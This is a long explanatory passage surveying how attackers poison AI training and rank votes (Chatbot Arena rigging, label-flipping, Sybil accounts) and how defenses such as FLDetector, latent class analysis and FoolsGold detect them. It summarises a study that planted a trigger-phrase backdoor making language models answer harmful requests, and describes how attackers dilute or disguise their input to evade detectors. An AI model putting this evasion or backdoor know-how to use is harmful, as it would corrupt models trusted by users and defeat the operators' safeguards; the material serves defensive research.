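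Suppose model A has a true 60% chance of beating B, but the published ratings imply 40%. A vote for B multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a vote for A multiplies it by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If an attacker votes in line with the published ratings, the ratio would take nearly 60 votes on such pairs, on average, to reach 100. It would take fewer votes if the published ratings had larger errors.

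In the experiments, more noise made attackers easier to detect but also changed the order of the models more. That is a serious drawback for a website whose main product is an accurate leaderboard. Adding noise would also be hard to reconcile with Arena's promise that anyone can check the leaderboard using the data it releases.

### How attackers get round the tests

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested several defenses on a simulated copy of the site with about 1.7 million real votes. One defense suspended any user who gave the same answer 100 times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes. It removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack that kept repeating one answer. The rule is easy to apply and few honest people would trigger it, but an attacker can avoid it by varying their answers.

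Min and colleagues also tried Huang and colleagues' test, which is based on simulated honest users. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, and it also caught a more efficient attack of Min and colleagues' own design. But when that attack included about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the improvement in rank. Another version of the attack was hard to detect even without normal votes.

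Adding a small share of ordinary votes hid most of the evidence of the attack but left most of the damage. At least in this simulation, the test would deter careless attackers but not those who knew about it.

The more efficient attacks are also harder to spot by looking for favouritism. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the promoted model's position. An attacker's record may therefore contain few votes for the promoted model, and a check for users who always vote for the same model would miss the attacker.

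Min and colleagues then tried filtering individual votes without using the user's record. They discarded a vote if past results made the winner a clear underdog. The strictest setting discarded upsets when the favourite had more than a 70% chance of winning, but their two attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. At the loosest setting, the attacks raised it by nine or ten. The filter would also discard votes from honest people who preferred the underdog, and the leaderboard would be slower to reflect that an old favourite had become worse than its rivals.

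These are all simulations. They show which tests fail against which strategies, but not how often anyone tries to manipulate the real site or how well its private checks work. An attacker who gets caught can also continue by spreading votes across other accounts.

### What the platform has changed

The site's public changes have mostly concerned votes and prompts. In July 2025, it began removing repeated prompts more strictly, which filters out about 10% of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). It also began using a language model to find prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its identity, and labelled fewer than 4% of votes as involving such prompts. Removing repeated prompts should make attacks more expensive, because an attacker who trains a classifier to recognise answers to particular prompts can't keep reusing them. Huang and colleagues estimated that each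 new prompt would cost about $2.20.

Later that month, LMArena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear together often. The change corrects an imbalance between old and new models, and the company didn't present it as a defense against manipulation.

In May 2026, the site started counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats that it had been turning into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these battles involve longer and harder prompts. People in them tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with had an advantage. Arena now corrects the ratings for both biases. In June 2026, it launched a separate leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks), which uses votes and other signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts.

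None of these updates describes a test of individual voters' records. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the site was adding login and reCAPTCHA checks, but Arena's April 2026 policy and its changelog entries from April to October 2026 don't mention how it screens voters. A company has good reason to keep such methods secret, so their absence from public pages is only weak evidence that Arena doesn't use them.

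The new votes show why this kind of test needs regular updating. If honest people vote differently in battles that begin as ordinary chats, a test based only on older votes could wrongly flag them as attackers. Honest people's standards can also change, so someone who marks two answers as bad today may have been happy with both a year ago. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this rise in expectations using Arena votes on models that haven't changed.

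### Comparing users with their own past

The tests so far compare a user with the crowd. This works on Arena because thousands of people vote on the same models. It is harder in a private chatbot, where almost every answer is different and may have no other votes. Comparing users with the crowd also penalises honest people with unusual tastes.

A trainer can compare a user's choices with that user's own past choices. Someone who likes short answers looks normal as long as they keep preferring them, but looks suspicious if they suddenly start choosing long answers that promote one company. However, honest users also change their minds, and this method can't detect someone who has been consistently dishonest from the start.

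Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, applied this idea to the updates that participants send to the server in federated learning. The server predicts each participant's next update from the previous one:

*ĝ*ᵢ(*t*) = *g*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + *H*(*t*) · [*w*(*t*) − *w*(*t* − 1)]

Here *g*ᵢ(*t* − 1) is the update participant *i* sent in the previous round, *w* is the shared model, and *H* is the server's estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how quickly updates change as the model changes. If a participant trains on the same data each round, their update should change mainly because the shared model has changed, so the server can predict it reasonably well.

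Suppose a model has a single parameter, the participant's last update was 0.5, *H* is 2 and the parameter has since increased by 0.1. The server predicts an update of 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. An update of 0.72 differs from the prediction by only 0.02, but an update of −3 differs by 3.7, which suggests that the participant didn't calculate it from the same data in the same way.

The server averages these errors over recent rounds to give each participant a suspicion score. *FedSECA* (2024) uses ten rounds when it compares FLDetector with other defenses. The server then uses the gap statistic to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it divides the participants into two groups and treats the one with higher scores as malicious. Otherwise, it removes nobody. Averaging makes it less likely that one strange update will get an honest participant removed.

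Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on three image datasets. They report that after it removed the malicious participants it found, existing methods could train an accurate model with the remaining participants. Those methods usually tolerate only a small number of attackers, so removing most attackers first is useful even if a few remain.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports less favourable results from later tests. FLDetector often failed to identify malicious participants accurately, because honest participants had different kinds of data and their updates were hard to tell apart from malicious ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest participants, especially when some attackers try to cause a specific error and others try only to make the model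 worse.

One likely reason is that FLDetector uses the same *H* for everyone. A phone used mainly for writing medical notes and one used for chatting may react differently to the same change in the shared model, so a single estimate will fit at least one of them badly. *FedRecover* (2022), a paper on repairing a model after an attack, found that using one estimate for all participants could leave the repaired model little better than random guessing. Repairing a model is more demanding than detecting an attack, but the result suggests that the predictions can be poor.

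The formula detects inconsistent updates, so it may miss poisoned data that produces consistent ones. A participant who trains normally on a fixed set of mislabelled data should produce updates that change in much the same way as an honest participant's. FLDetector is therefore better suited to detecting attackers who manipulate the update itself. It also needs an update from the previous round, which is a problem if phones take part only occasionally.

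Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, use participants' past updates to separate malicious participants from unreliable ones. They report success with up to 47.5% of participants malicious and 10% unreliable. This distinction is useful because it helps operators decide whether to repair a broken sensor or ban an attacker.

### Why it helps to group inputs by source

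A mathematical result also supports keeping track of which inputs came from the same person. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider a trainer who wants to learn how often each of several outcomes occurs, such as how often people prefer each model. Many sources each supply a batch of *k* samples. A fraction ε of the sources are malicious and can send anything they like after seeing all the honest batches. Qiao and Valiant show that the trainer can keep the error to the order of ε/√*k*, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources.

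If the trainer sees only individual samples without their sources, the error can be of order ε. Grouping samples by source therefore makes the error much smaller when each source supplies many samples.

Suppose honest users answer "yes" to a question half the time, and 10% of users are malicious and want to make "yes" look more popular. If each user answers once, the malicious users can all say "yes". The share of "yes" answers becomes 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%, which is 5 points too high. The trainer can't tell which users are lying, because half of the honest ones also said "yes".

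Now suppose each user answers 100 times. A malicious user who always says "yes" is easy to spot. Honest users' shares of "yes" answers vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. To blend in, the malicious users have to stay close to that range, perhaps by saying "yes" 60% of the time. The overall share is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%, which is 1 point too high. With 10,000 answers each, the standard deviation is half a point, and malicious users who stay within two standard deviations raise the result by at most 0.1 points.

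This also explains why the trainer doesn't have to identify every malicious user. The trainer can easily discount users who send very unusual batches, and users who closely imitate honest ones can't do much damage. Min and colleagues' attack did keep most of its effect while avoiding detection, but the site's test was not designed to achieve Qiao and Valiant's bound, and a very small change in the ratings can change the order of a leaderboard.

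Short records again limit the benefit of grouping. With Arena's average of 3.5 votes per user, 1/√*k* is about 0.53, so grouping would reduce the scale of the error by only about half. With a hundred votes per user, grouping would reduce it by a factor of ten.

The first algorithm was also too slow for problems with many possible outcomes, because its running time grew exponentially with the number of outcomes (*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, 2019). Researchers have since found much faster methods, including one in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019). According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the number of batches that method needs is roughly proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of outcomes and ε is the fraction of sources that are malicious. With 100 outcomes and 10%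 of sources malicious, this is about 10,000 batches, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

User feedback only partly satisfies the bound's assumptions. Honest sources must be in the majority, each must draw its samples independently, and they must have nearly the same preferences. If their preferences can differ from the overall pattern by up to η, the error is of order η + ε/√*k*, and collecting more votes from each person doesn't reduce the η term. This is a serious problem for preference votes, because differences between honest people can be much larger than the shift an attacker needs to change the result.

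Finally, ε is the fraction of sources that are malicious, and the trainer has to know which sources are really separate. If one attacker among a thousand users opens 500 more accounts, ε rises from 0.1% to about a third.

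## How a coordinated attack differs from a single bad actor

Opening extra accounts raises the malicious share of users. It also shortens each account's record, which makes bad labels harder to tell from honest mistakes.

Suppose an attacker needs to get 500 wrong labels into a training set, and honest users disagree with the model's predictions 6% of the time. With a single account, the attacker might submit 5,000 labels, 500 of them wrong and the rest matching the model. An honest user would disagree with the model on about 300 of 5,000 labels, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 17. The attacker's 500 disagreements are about 12 standard deviations above that average, far too many to be explained by chance.

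Now suppose the attacker spreads the work over 100 accounts, each of which submits 50 labels and gets five wrong. Honest users average three disagreements in 50 labels, and about 18% of them have five or more, so none of the attacker's accounts stands out.

In general, if honest users disagree at rate *p*, an account with *n* labels and disagreement rate *q* is this many standard deviations above expectation:

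*z* = (*q* − *p*)√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Dividing the labels equally among *m* accounts leaves *q* unchanged but divides *z* by √*m*. With 100 accounts, 12 standard deviations become 1.2.

Pooling the 100 accounts gives the original figure of 500 disagreements in 5,000 labels, but the trainer has to know which accounts to pool. If the site also has 9,900 honest users and the trainer pools everyone, the extra disagreements are spread across half a million labels, and the total is again only 1.2 standard deviations too high. Pooling the accounts with the most disagreements doesn't help either, because among 10,000 honest users, the worst hundred would have about eight or more disagreements each and look more suspicious than the attacker's accounts. The trainer therefore needs some other reason to group accounts, such as similar content or matching timing.

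Pooling labels by subject also helps. If the 500 wrong labels all concern one company, the trainer can ignore the other 4,500 and look only at labels about that company. Honest users would disagree with the model about 30 times in 500, while the attacker's accounts disagree every time. This only works if the model is right about the company and the subject isn't unusually contentious among honest users.

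An attacker may also need fewer wrong labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an annotator who can change which answer wins but can't change the prompt or the answers, and calls this arguably the most realistic case. Its method takes a planned set of false preferences and looks for a smaller set that would train the same reward model. If an attacker could cut 500 wrong labels to 250 this way, the 100 accounts would average 2.5 disagreements each, fewer than honest users have. Even the pooled record would be three standard deviations below expectation, and a trainer looking for trolls would take that as a good sign.

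### Attackers who become the consensus

These calculations treat the model's predictions as fixed. But in cross-validation by user, a large enough group can pull the predictions towards its own answers, so that honest users have the high disagreement rates. One person with one account can rarely supply enough data to do this.

Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose five randomly chosen users label each message, attackers always lie, and honest users never make mistakes. If 20% of users are attackers, the majority is wrong on about 6% of messages. At 40% it is wrong on 32%, and at 60% on 68%.

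Coordinated attackers only need to outnumber the honest users who label the subject they target. If 20 honest people have voted on a claim, 21 accounts can outvote them, even on a site with millions of users. The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix had the same advantage, since they probably supplied most of the labels on unsafe messages.

Filtering can then make things worse. If the trainer removes the users who most often disagree with the model on that subject, the filter will remove the 20 honest people, and the next model will learn about the subject only from the attackers' 21 accounts.

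### Latent class analysis

Ilagan designed his method of comparing users with each other partly for this situation. A majority vote looks at how many people gave each answer. Latent class analysis looks at who tends to agree with whom, so it can find two opposing camps whatever their sizes. It works like this:

1. Give each message to several randomly chosen users. This produces a table with a row for each message and a column for each user, with most cells empty.
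2. Start with a guess about which of two clusters, A or B, each message belongs to.
3. For each user, estimate how often they mark messages safe in cluster A and how often they do so in cluster B.
4. Use these tendencies to recalculate the probability that each message belongs to A.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle, then put each message in its more probable cluster.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If π_A and π_B are the shares of messages in the two clusters, then

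P(A | labels) = π_A ∏ P(labelᵤ | A) / [ π_A ∏ P(labelᵤ | A) + π_B ∏ P(labelᵤ | B) ]

where the products run over the users *u* who labelled the message.

In the paper's illustration, cluster A contains 70% of the messages. One user marks 91% of A and 14% of B as safe, and a second user marks 35% of A and 73% of B as safe. If the first user marks a message safe, the probability that it belongs to A is 94%. If the second user then marks it unsafe, the probability rises to 97%. The second user usually contradicts the first on messages in A, so this contradiction is further evidence that the message belongs to A.

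The labels would fit equally well if the two clusters' names were swapped, so Ilagan has to assume that most messages are safe. This means trusting the chatbot instead of the users, and he warns that the assumption may fail for a small batch. If users also write the messages, a coordinated group might be able to deliberately violate the assumption by sending mostly unsafe ones.

In the simulations, Ilagan assigned each message to five of the 50 users, which left 90% of the table empty. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users. "Diligent" trolls gave the wrong label 80% or 95% of the time, while "lazy" trolls chose a label at random at the same rates. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. Either 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe. He ran each combination of settings 500 times and compared the method with a majority vote.

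The hardest case for a majority vote was when 90% of users were diligent trolls who lied 95% of the time. The majority would then be right on only about 2% of messages. Latent class analysis, which can reverse a consistent liar's answers, still recovered the labels with high accuracy.

When the same number of trolls answered at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. With only five helpers among 50 users, about 58% of the messages would have had no label from a helper, and the other labels contained little useful information. Many users answering carelessly are therefore a bigger problem for this method than many users who consistently lie.

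Ilagan argues that cross-validation would have failed in the same cases as the majority vote because it also relies on a consensus. This is plausible but untested. Cross-validation uses a classifier trained on the text of the messages, so what the classifier learns from one insult can help it judge another. Latent class analysis does not use the text and can do little with a message that only one person has labelled.

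The method also requires at least twice as many messages as users. Each user must have used both labels, or the trainer has to drop that user from the analysis. That would remove trolls who mark everything safe and, if 10% of messages were unsafe, about one helper in 20 by chance. For a fixed number of labels per message, adding users made the results worse, which is discouraging for a product with millions of users.

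More importantly, the simulated trolls lied about every kind of message. The method gives each user one pair of tendencies, so an account that labels 45 messages honestly and lies about five on a chosen subject would look like a slightly careless helper. Latent class analysis can deal with a hostile majority that lies about everything, but not with the 100 accounts that dilute their lies with honest labels.

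### What a few trusted ratings can do

A trainer who doesn't want to assume which group of raters is honest can check some items personally. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how well this can work when most raters may be colluding against the trainer.

In this model, *n* people rate *n* items whose true quality lies between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest know exactly how the reliable raters behave, and they can collude and give any ratings they like. The trainer gives each person about *k* random items to rate, rates *k*₀ items personally and wants to find the best β*n* items.

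The trainer can, with 99% probability, find βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best ones, as long as

*k* ≥ *C*₁ / (β α³ ε⁴) and *k*₀ ≥ *C*₂ log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Neither number depends on *n*. The trainer does no more checking for a million items than for a thousand, and the guarantee holds even when reliable raters are a small minority.

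However, each rater has to rate an enormous number of items. Suppose 10% of raters are reliable, the trainer wants the better half of the items, and ε is 0.1. Ignoring the constants, the trainer rates about 1,000 items, which is manageable, but each rater needs to rate 20 million. If half the raters are reliable, each still needs to rate 160,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the one for the trainer is close to the minimum. The theorem shows that the problem isn't hopeless even when a majority of raters collude, but the method is impractical for chatbot feedback.

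The proof relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are better, so that they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of all raters. If α is 10%, there can be at most ten separate clusters of that size. Colluders can build as many as nine convincing false clusters, but the trainer only has to check ten clusters against a few trusted ratings and keep the one that fits best.

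Finding the clusters is difficult because two raters will usually have rated no items in common. The algorithm therefore fills in a complete table of which items each person would place in the top fraction β. The reliable raters' rows should be nearly identical, so the algorithm looks for a table that fits the existing ratings while limiting the nuclear norm, which tends to be small when a table contains few distinct patterns. It then scores each row against the trainer's ratings, averages the best αn rows and picks the items from that average.

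If reliable raters are in the minority, the trainer has to rate some items personally. Attackers could behave exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, which would produce a second group as coherent as the first. The trainer couldn't tell from those ratings alone which group was reliable, and the same ambiguity arises in latent class analysis. Steinhardt and colleagues have the trainer rate items after everyone else has finished, so that attackers can't shape their answers around the trainer's.

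Two of the assumptions fit paid rating work much better than public feedback. The first is that the trainer chooses at random who rates what. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, and the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* relied on that freedom. The second is that reliable raters make independent errors. Even paid raters may not, since they often work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that those conditions may affect what raters notice, tolerate and reward. If so, some honest raters will make the same mistakes, and a thousand ratings will contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

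Later papers studied how small the share of good raters can be. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that it can be exponentially small in *r*, the number of items each person rates, even if the trainer knows the true answers for only a constant number of items. But this result requires more than *n*^*r* raters, where *n* is the number of items. With 1,000 items and three ratings per person, that is over a billion people.

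*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that when bad workers are the majority, the trainer can tolerate losing some good workers, provided that every round removes a larger fraction of the bad ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers are good, and each round removes half the bad workers and a tenth of the good ones. The share of good workers rises to 31% after one round, 45% after two, and 59% after three. At that point ordinary majority voting starts to work again, although 54 good workers have been removed.

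Another option is to predict each person's judgment instead of looking for one verdict that suits everyone. In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023) trained models to predict how each annotator would judge the sentiment of a Reddit comment. In one experiment, up to half of the 82 annotators were malicious and marked as negative every comment containing one of 15 common words, such as "god" or "government". Ferdinan and Kocoń then tested predictions for the genuine annotators only.

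Models given the identity of each labeler outperformed an ordinary model at every level of attack, and their advantage grew as the malicious group got larger. This is probably because such a model can attribute the strange labels to the users who gave them instead of changing how it treats the word "government". The approach requires some earlier labels from each user, so it helps less with new users. A company that wants the same facts or safety rules for all users must still decide whose labels to follow.

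### Splitting an attack between training stages

Attackers can also divide their work between stages of training. A company may get its fine-tuning examples and preference data from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when both datasets are poisoned.

The researchers used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt included the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." In the fine-tuning data, they added the phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. In the preference data, they added it to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

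Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase. Preference training on clean data then brought that rate close to zero. A company that tested only the finished model would conclude that the poison in its fine-tuning data had done no harm.

What happened next depended on how the model learned from preferences. One method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that relies on a separate reward model. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean, but the combination largely succeeded. Here two attacks that failed alone did succeed together, at least on the larger models. (The text describes the 1.7-billion-parameter model as entirely resistant, although the caption to one of the successful combined results names that model.)

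A likely explanation is that the two attacks complemented each other. The poisoned reward model would favour harmful answers after the phrase, but it would have none to reward if the model always refused. The poisoned fine-tuning examples made the model give such answers some of the time.

With DPO, which uses no reward model, the second attack worked almost as well alone. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8% of the time, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs succeeded every time. Sanderson and colleagues present the combination as the better use of a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) isn't interchangeable with 0.5% of the pairs. They also describe each attacker as seeming negligible alone, which is true for PPO but not for the second attack under DPO.

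The two attackers have to coordinate. When the researchers gave each attack its own phrase, as two strangers might, each phrase had a separate effect, and the later attack dominated when a prompt contained both. In the PPO version, the fine-tuning attacker's phrase no longer had any measurable effect. When a model went through clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO, the fine-tuning poison largely disappeared, and the poisoned reward model couldn't restore it.

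A company that keeps separate contributor records for each dataset could miss this kind of attack. One supplier might contribute a few dozen odd examples and another might flip a few per cent of preferences, without either reaching the threshold for investigation. The shared phrase links them, but the company can only find it by comparing the datasets. Even then, the phrase may not stand out, because Sanderson and colleagues deliberately used ordinary wording.

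### Collusion between attackers with different aims

The attackers discussed so far all want the trained model to misbehave in the same way. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", covers attackers with different goals. It defines collusion as explicit coordination in which the result of one attack improves another. It doesn't cover large groups of contributors who poison one dataset together.

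There are at least 28 papers on cases where one attacker poisons the training data and another attacks the finished model. For example, the first attacker can add unusual records that make the model memorise more of its training data. The second can then find out more easily whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The second attacker never contributes any data, so the trainer won't find them by comparing contributors. The first attacker's record may also look better than expected, because data designed to increase memorisation doesn't have to contradict the model's predictions as a false label does.

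Another 12 papers concern pairs of attackers who both act after training, so there is no poisoned input to find. Duddu and colleagues tested one such pair on models trained on celebrity photographs. One attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the training photographs and was right 70% of the time. Using a copy of the model stolen by the other attacker raised this to 99%. A company could look for this kind of collusion in its query logs, but its records of who contributed training data would not help.

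Attackers can also interfere with each other. In one experiment, poisoning 5% of a set of images reduced how often a stolen copy agreed with the original model from 67% to 40%. But the poison also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the thief was copying a much worse model. It's hard to know how much of the drop in agreement would remain with a subtler poison that left the model's ordinary performance intact.

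The survey also describes how larger groups could work. One poisoner could prepare a model for several later attackers at once, or each attack could supply information for the next. Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), the research group's summary of this work, suggests that attackers might sell information to each other or share costs. These motives are reasonable, but the experiments only test whether the attacks combine well, so they don't show whether anyone is running such a market. Duddu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method for predicting which attacks combine is a rule of thumb based on correlations. They checked the method in five new cases.

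### One person with many accounts, or many people

A hundred accounts that push the same false claim may belong to one person or to a hundred. The two kinds of attack may have the same effect on the model, but they leave different traces.

Sybil accounts may share devices, network addresses, payment details or creation dates unless their operator is careful. Their messages may sound alike because one person or one script wrote them. Their histories are often sparse, because giving each of 100 accounts a believable past takes a lot of work. The accounts may also be active one at a time, since one person working by hand can't operate all of them at once.

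People who collude usually have their own phones and ways of writing, and some may have years of honest votes behind them. They share a target, and their activity often rises suddenly after somebody organises the campaign. They may also leave evidence elsewhere, such as a forum post asking people to join. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) studies how groups like this can submit altered data together to make a platform serve their interests. According to the paper, a group needs to estimate its effect before acting, because its members may face risks when they change their data. A campaign that recruits openly until it has enough people gives the platform some warning.

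The difference affects how the trainer should pool the evidence. If 100 accounts belong to one person, the trainer can treat their entire histories as one record. If they belong to 100 people, pooling everything would mix the campaign with thousands of unrelated honest votes and weaken the signal. In that case, it makes more sense to pool only the votes on the disputed subject around the time of the campaign.

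A company should also respond differently to Sybil accounts and colluding users. It loses little by discarding everything from Sybil accounts. Colluding users' other feedback may be good, so the company could discard only their votes from the campaign. Members of a campaign may not think of themselves as attackers. For instance, people who vote down a chatbot's answers about their employer may believe they are correcting a bias.

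Honest people can also act alike without coordinating. Paid raters may share a misleading instruction or a tiring shift, and members of the public may react to the same news story. If a hundred customers hit the same bug one afternoon, they will send similar complaints, each from a different device and an account with an ordinary history. Their votes alone could look much like those of people who had arranged to complain together.

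## Finding groups through similar content and matching timing

A trainer needs a reason to think several accounts are working together before pooling their records. The usual reason is that the accounts resemble each other more than those of independent people do. They may push the model in the same direction, vote on the same subjects, act at the same times or share a device.

A single coincidence proves little, because a large site has so many pairs of users. Suppose 10,000 honest users each vote on five subjects picked at random from 10,000. Of the 50 million pairs, about 125,000 will share one subject by chance and about 100 will share two. The expected number that share three is 0.03. Real people overlap much more than this because they crowd onto popular subjects, but several unusual choices in common are still far stronger evidence than one.

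### How FoolsGold compares participants

In federated learning, the server can compare the updates themselves. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed a defence called FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too much alike. FLDetector compares participants with their own past, whereas FoolsGold compares them with each other. The server does the following in each round:

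1. Add up all the updates each participant has sent so far. If Δᵢ,ₜ is participant *i*'s update in round *t*, the participant's history is *H*ᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of histories, *s*ᵢⱼ = *H*ᵢ · *H*ⱼ / (|*H*ᵢ| |*H*ⱼ|). This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
3. Find each participant's closest match, *v*ᵢ = maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ.
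4. "Pardon" participants who happen to resemble a more suspicious account. If *v*ⱼ is greater than *v*ᵢ, multiply *s*ᵢⱼ by *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ when scoring participant *i*.
5. Give each participant the score *a*ᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, then divide all the scores by the highest one.
6. Turn the score into a weight, κ(ln[*a*ᵢ/(1 − *a*ᵢ)] + 0.5), where κ is a constant. Raise negative weights to 0 and cut weights above 1 to 1.

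The server multiplies each participant's new update by the weight before applying it to the model.

FoolsGold uses each device's whole history because devices train on a random sample of their data in each round, so two Sybils' updates can look different in any one round. Over many rounds, these random differences partly cancel out, while the effect of the Sybils' shared aim accumulates. FoolsGold compares the direction of updates and ignores their size because an attacker can easily make an update larger or smaller, but changing its direction changes what the model learns.

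Suppose a model has only two parameters. An honest participant, A, has a history of (−3, 4), and two Sybils, B and C, have histories of (4, 3) and (3, 4). The similarity between A and B is 0, between A and C it is 7/25 = 0.28, and between B and C it is 24/25 = 0.96. With κ at 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Participant | Closest match | After pardoning | Score | Rescaled score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
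| A (honest) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| B (Sybil) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C (Sybil) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The server therefore ignores both Sybils. The last step turns rescaled scores below about 0.38 into 0 and those above about 0.62 into 1. Without it, each Sybil would keep a weight of 0.04, and an attacker could make up for the low weight by opening more accounts.

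Pardoning makes no difference in this example, because rescaling gives A full weight anyway. But suppose a second honest participant, D, joins, whose history of (4.8, −1.4) has a similarity of 0.6 with B's. Without pardoning, D's weight would be 0.72. Pardoning lowers D's similarity to B to 0.6 × 0.6/0.96 = 0.375, and D gets full weight.

Rescaling also makes FoolsGold's measure of similarity relative rather than absolute. The least similar participant always gets full weight, and the server weights everyone else by comparison. This works if honest participants vary more than Sybils do, but fails badly otherwise.

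### What FoolsGold stopped

Most of the experiments by Fung and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants each held the images of one digit. The Sybils held images of 1s labeled 7 and tried to make the model read every 1 as a 7.

Without a defence, one attacker made the model read 36% of the 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised that to 96%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so someone checking the overall results might not have noticed. The two Sybils were a sixth of the participants, but only one honest participant had any 1s, so the Sybils outnumbered honest participants two to one on that digit.

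FoolsGold stopped this attack when it used up to nine Sybils, and still stopped it when 990 Sybils joined the ten honest participants. It also did well in most of the tests on faces, network traffic and product reviews. In MNIST tests that covered every combination of true digit and false label with five Sybils, the attack never succeeded on more than 2% of the targeted images.

Multi-Krum, a well-known defence, did much worse. It removes the updates that are furthest from their nearest neighbours and averages the rest. When each honest participant holds examples of a different digit, their updates are far apart, while the Sybils' updates are close together. Multi-Krum therefore removed honest participants' updates, even though the researchers had set it to the exact number of attackers.

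*ProDiGy* (2025) points out that robust aggregation methods like Multi-Krum treat similar updates as a sign of honesty, while Sybil defences treat them as a possible sign of collusion. Similarity alone can't show which interpretation is right, because that depends on how varied the honest participants are.

Judging each update alone did no better. Fung and colleagues tried rejecting any update that made the model worse on a test set covering all ten digits. This rejected all five Sybils, but also nine of the ten honest participants, sparing only the one with the 1s. An update based only on 4s, for example, makes the model worse at recognizing other digits.

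FoolsGold seems to need less variety among honest participants than its design suggests. When Fung and colleagues gave every honest participant a random mixture of all the digits, the attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Random sampling kept the honest updates somewhat different, and the wrong labels gave the Sybils' updates something in common. Adding correctly labeled examples to the Sybils' data hardly helped the attacker.

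For the main results, the researchers used a simpler method than the one above, comparing only the current round's updates. They tested histories separately, against five Sybils whose data was 80% poisoned and who trained on one example at a time. Using histories stopped this attack, which otherwise succeeded.

These experiments had at most 50 honest participants. FoolsGold compares every pair of participants, and Fung and colleagues needed less than 1.5 seconds for the 1,225 pairs among 50 participants. A million participants would form about 500 billion pairs, so a large company would have to find likely matches without comparing every pair.

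### The lone attacker

FoolsGold is weak against a lone attacker, as Fung and colleagues acknowledge. Such an attacker resembles no other participant, so the server has no reason to reduce their weight and may even rate them the most trustworthy participant. FoolsGold performed worst in the tests with one attacker. On the network-traffic data, it wrongly flagged an honest participant as colluding with that attacker, and the model became worse at recognising that participant's kind of traffic.

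Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which can handle a small, known number of attackers. In their test, a lone attacker and five Sybils attacked at once. Each defence failed on its own, but the combination stopped both attacks. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such a combination adds nothing against an attacker who can already beat Krum, though they didn't test FoolsGold with Multi-Krum.

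This blind spot matters less if the trainer also checks individual records, because all of a lone attacker's poison is in one account's history.

### How attackers disguise the resemblance

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make Sybils look different without weakening the attack. In one method, two Sybils add opposite noise to their updates. If the poisoned updates are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the noise is ζ, they send

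*a*₁ + ζ and *a*₂ − ζ

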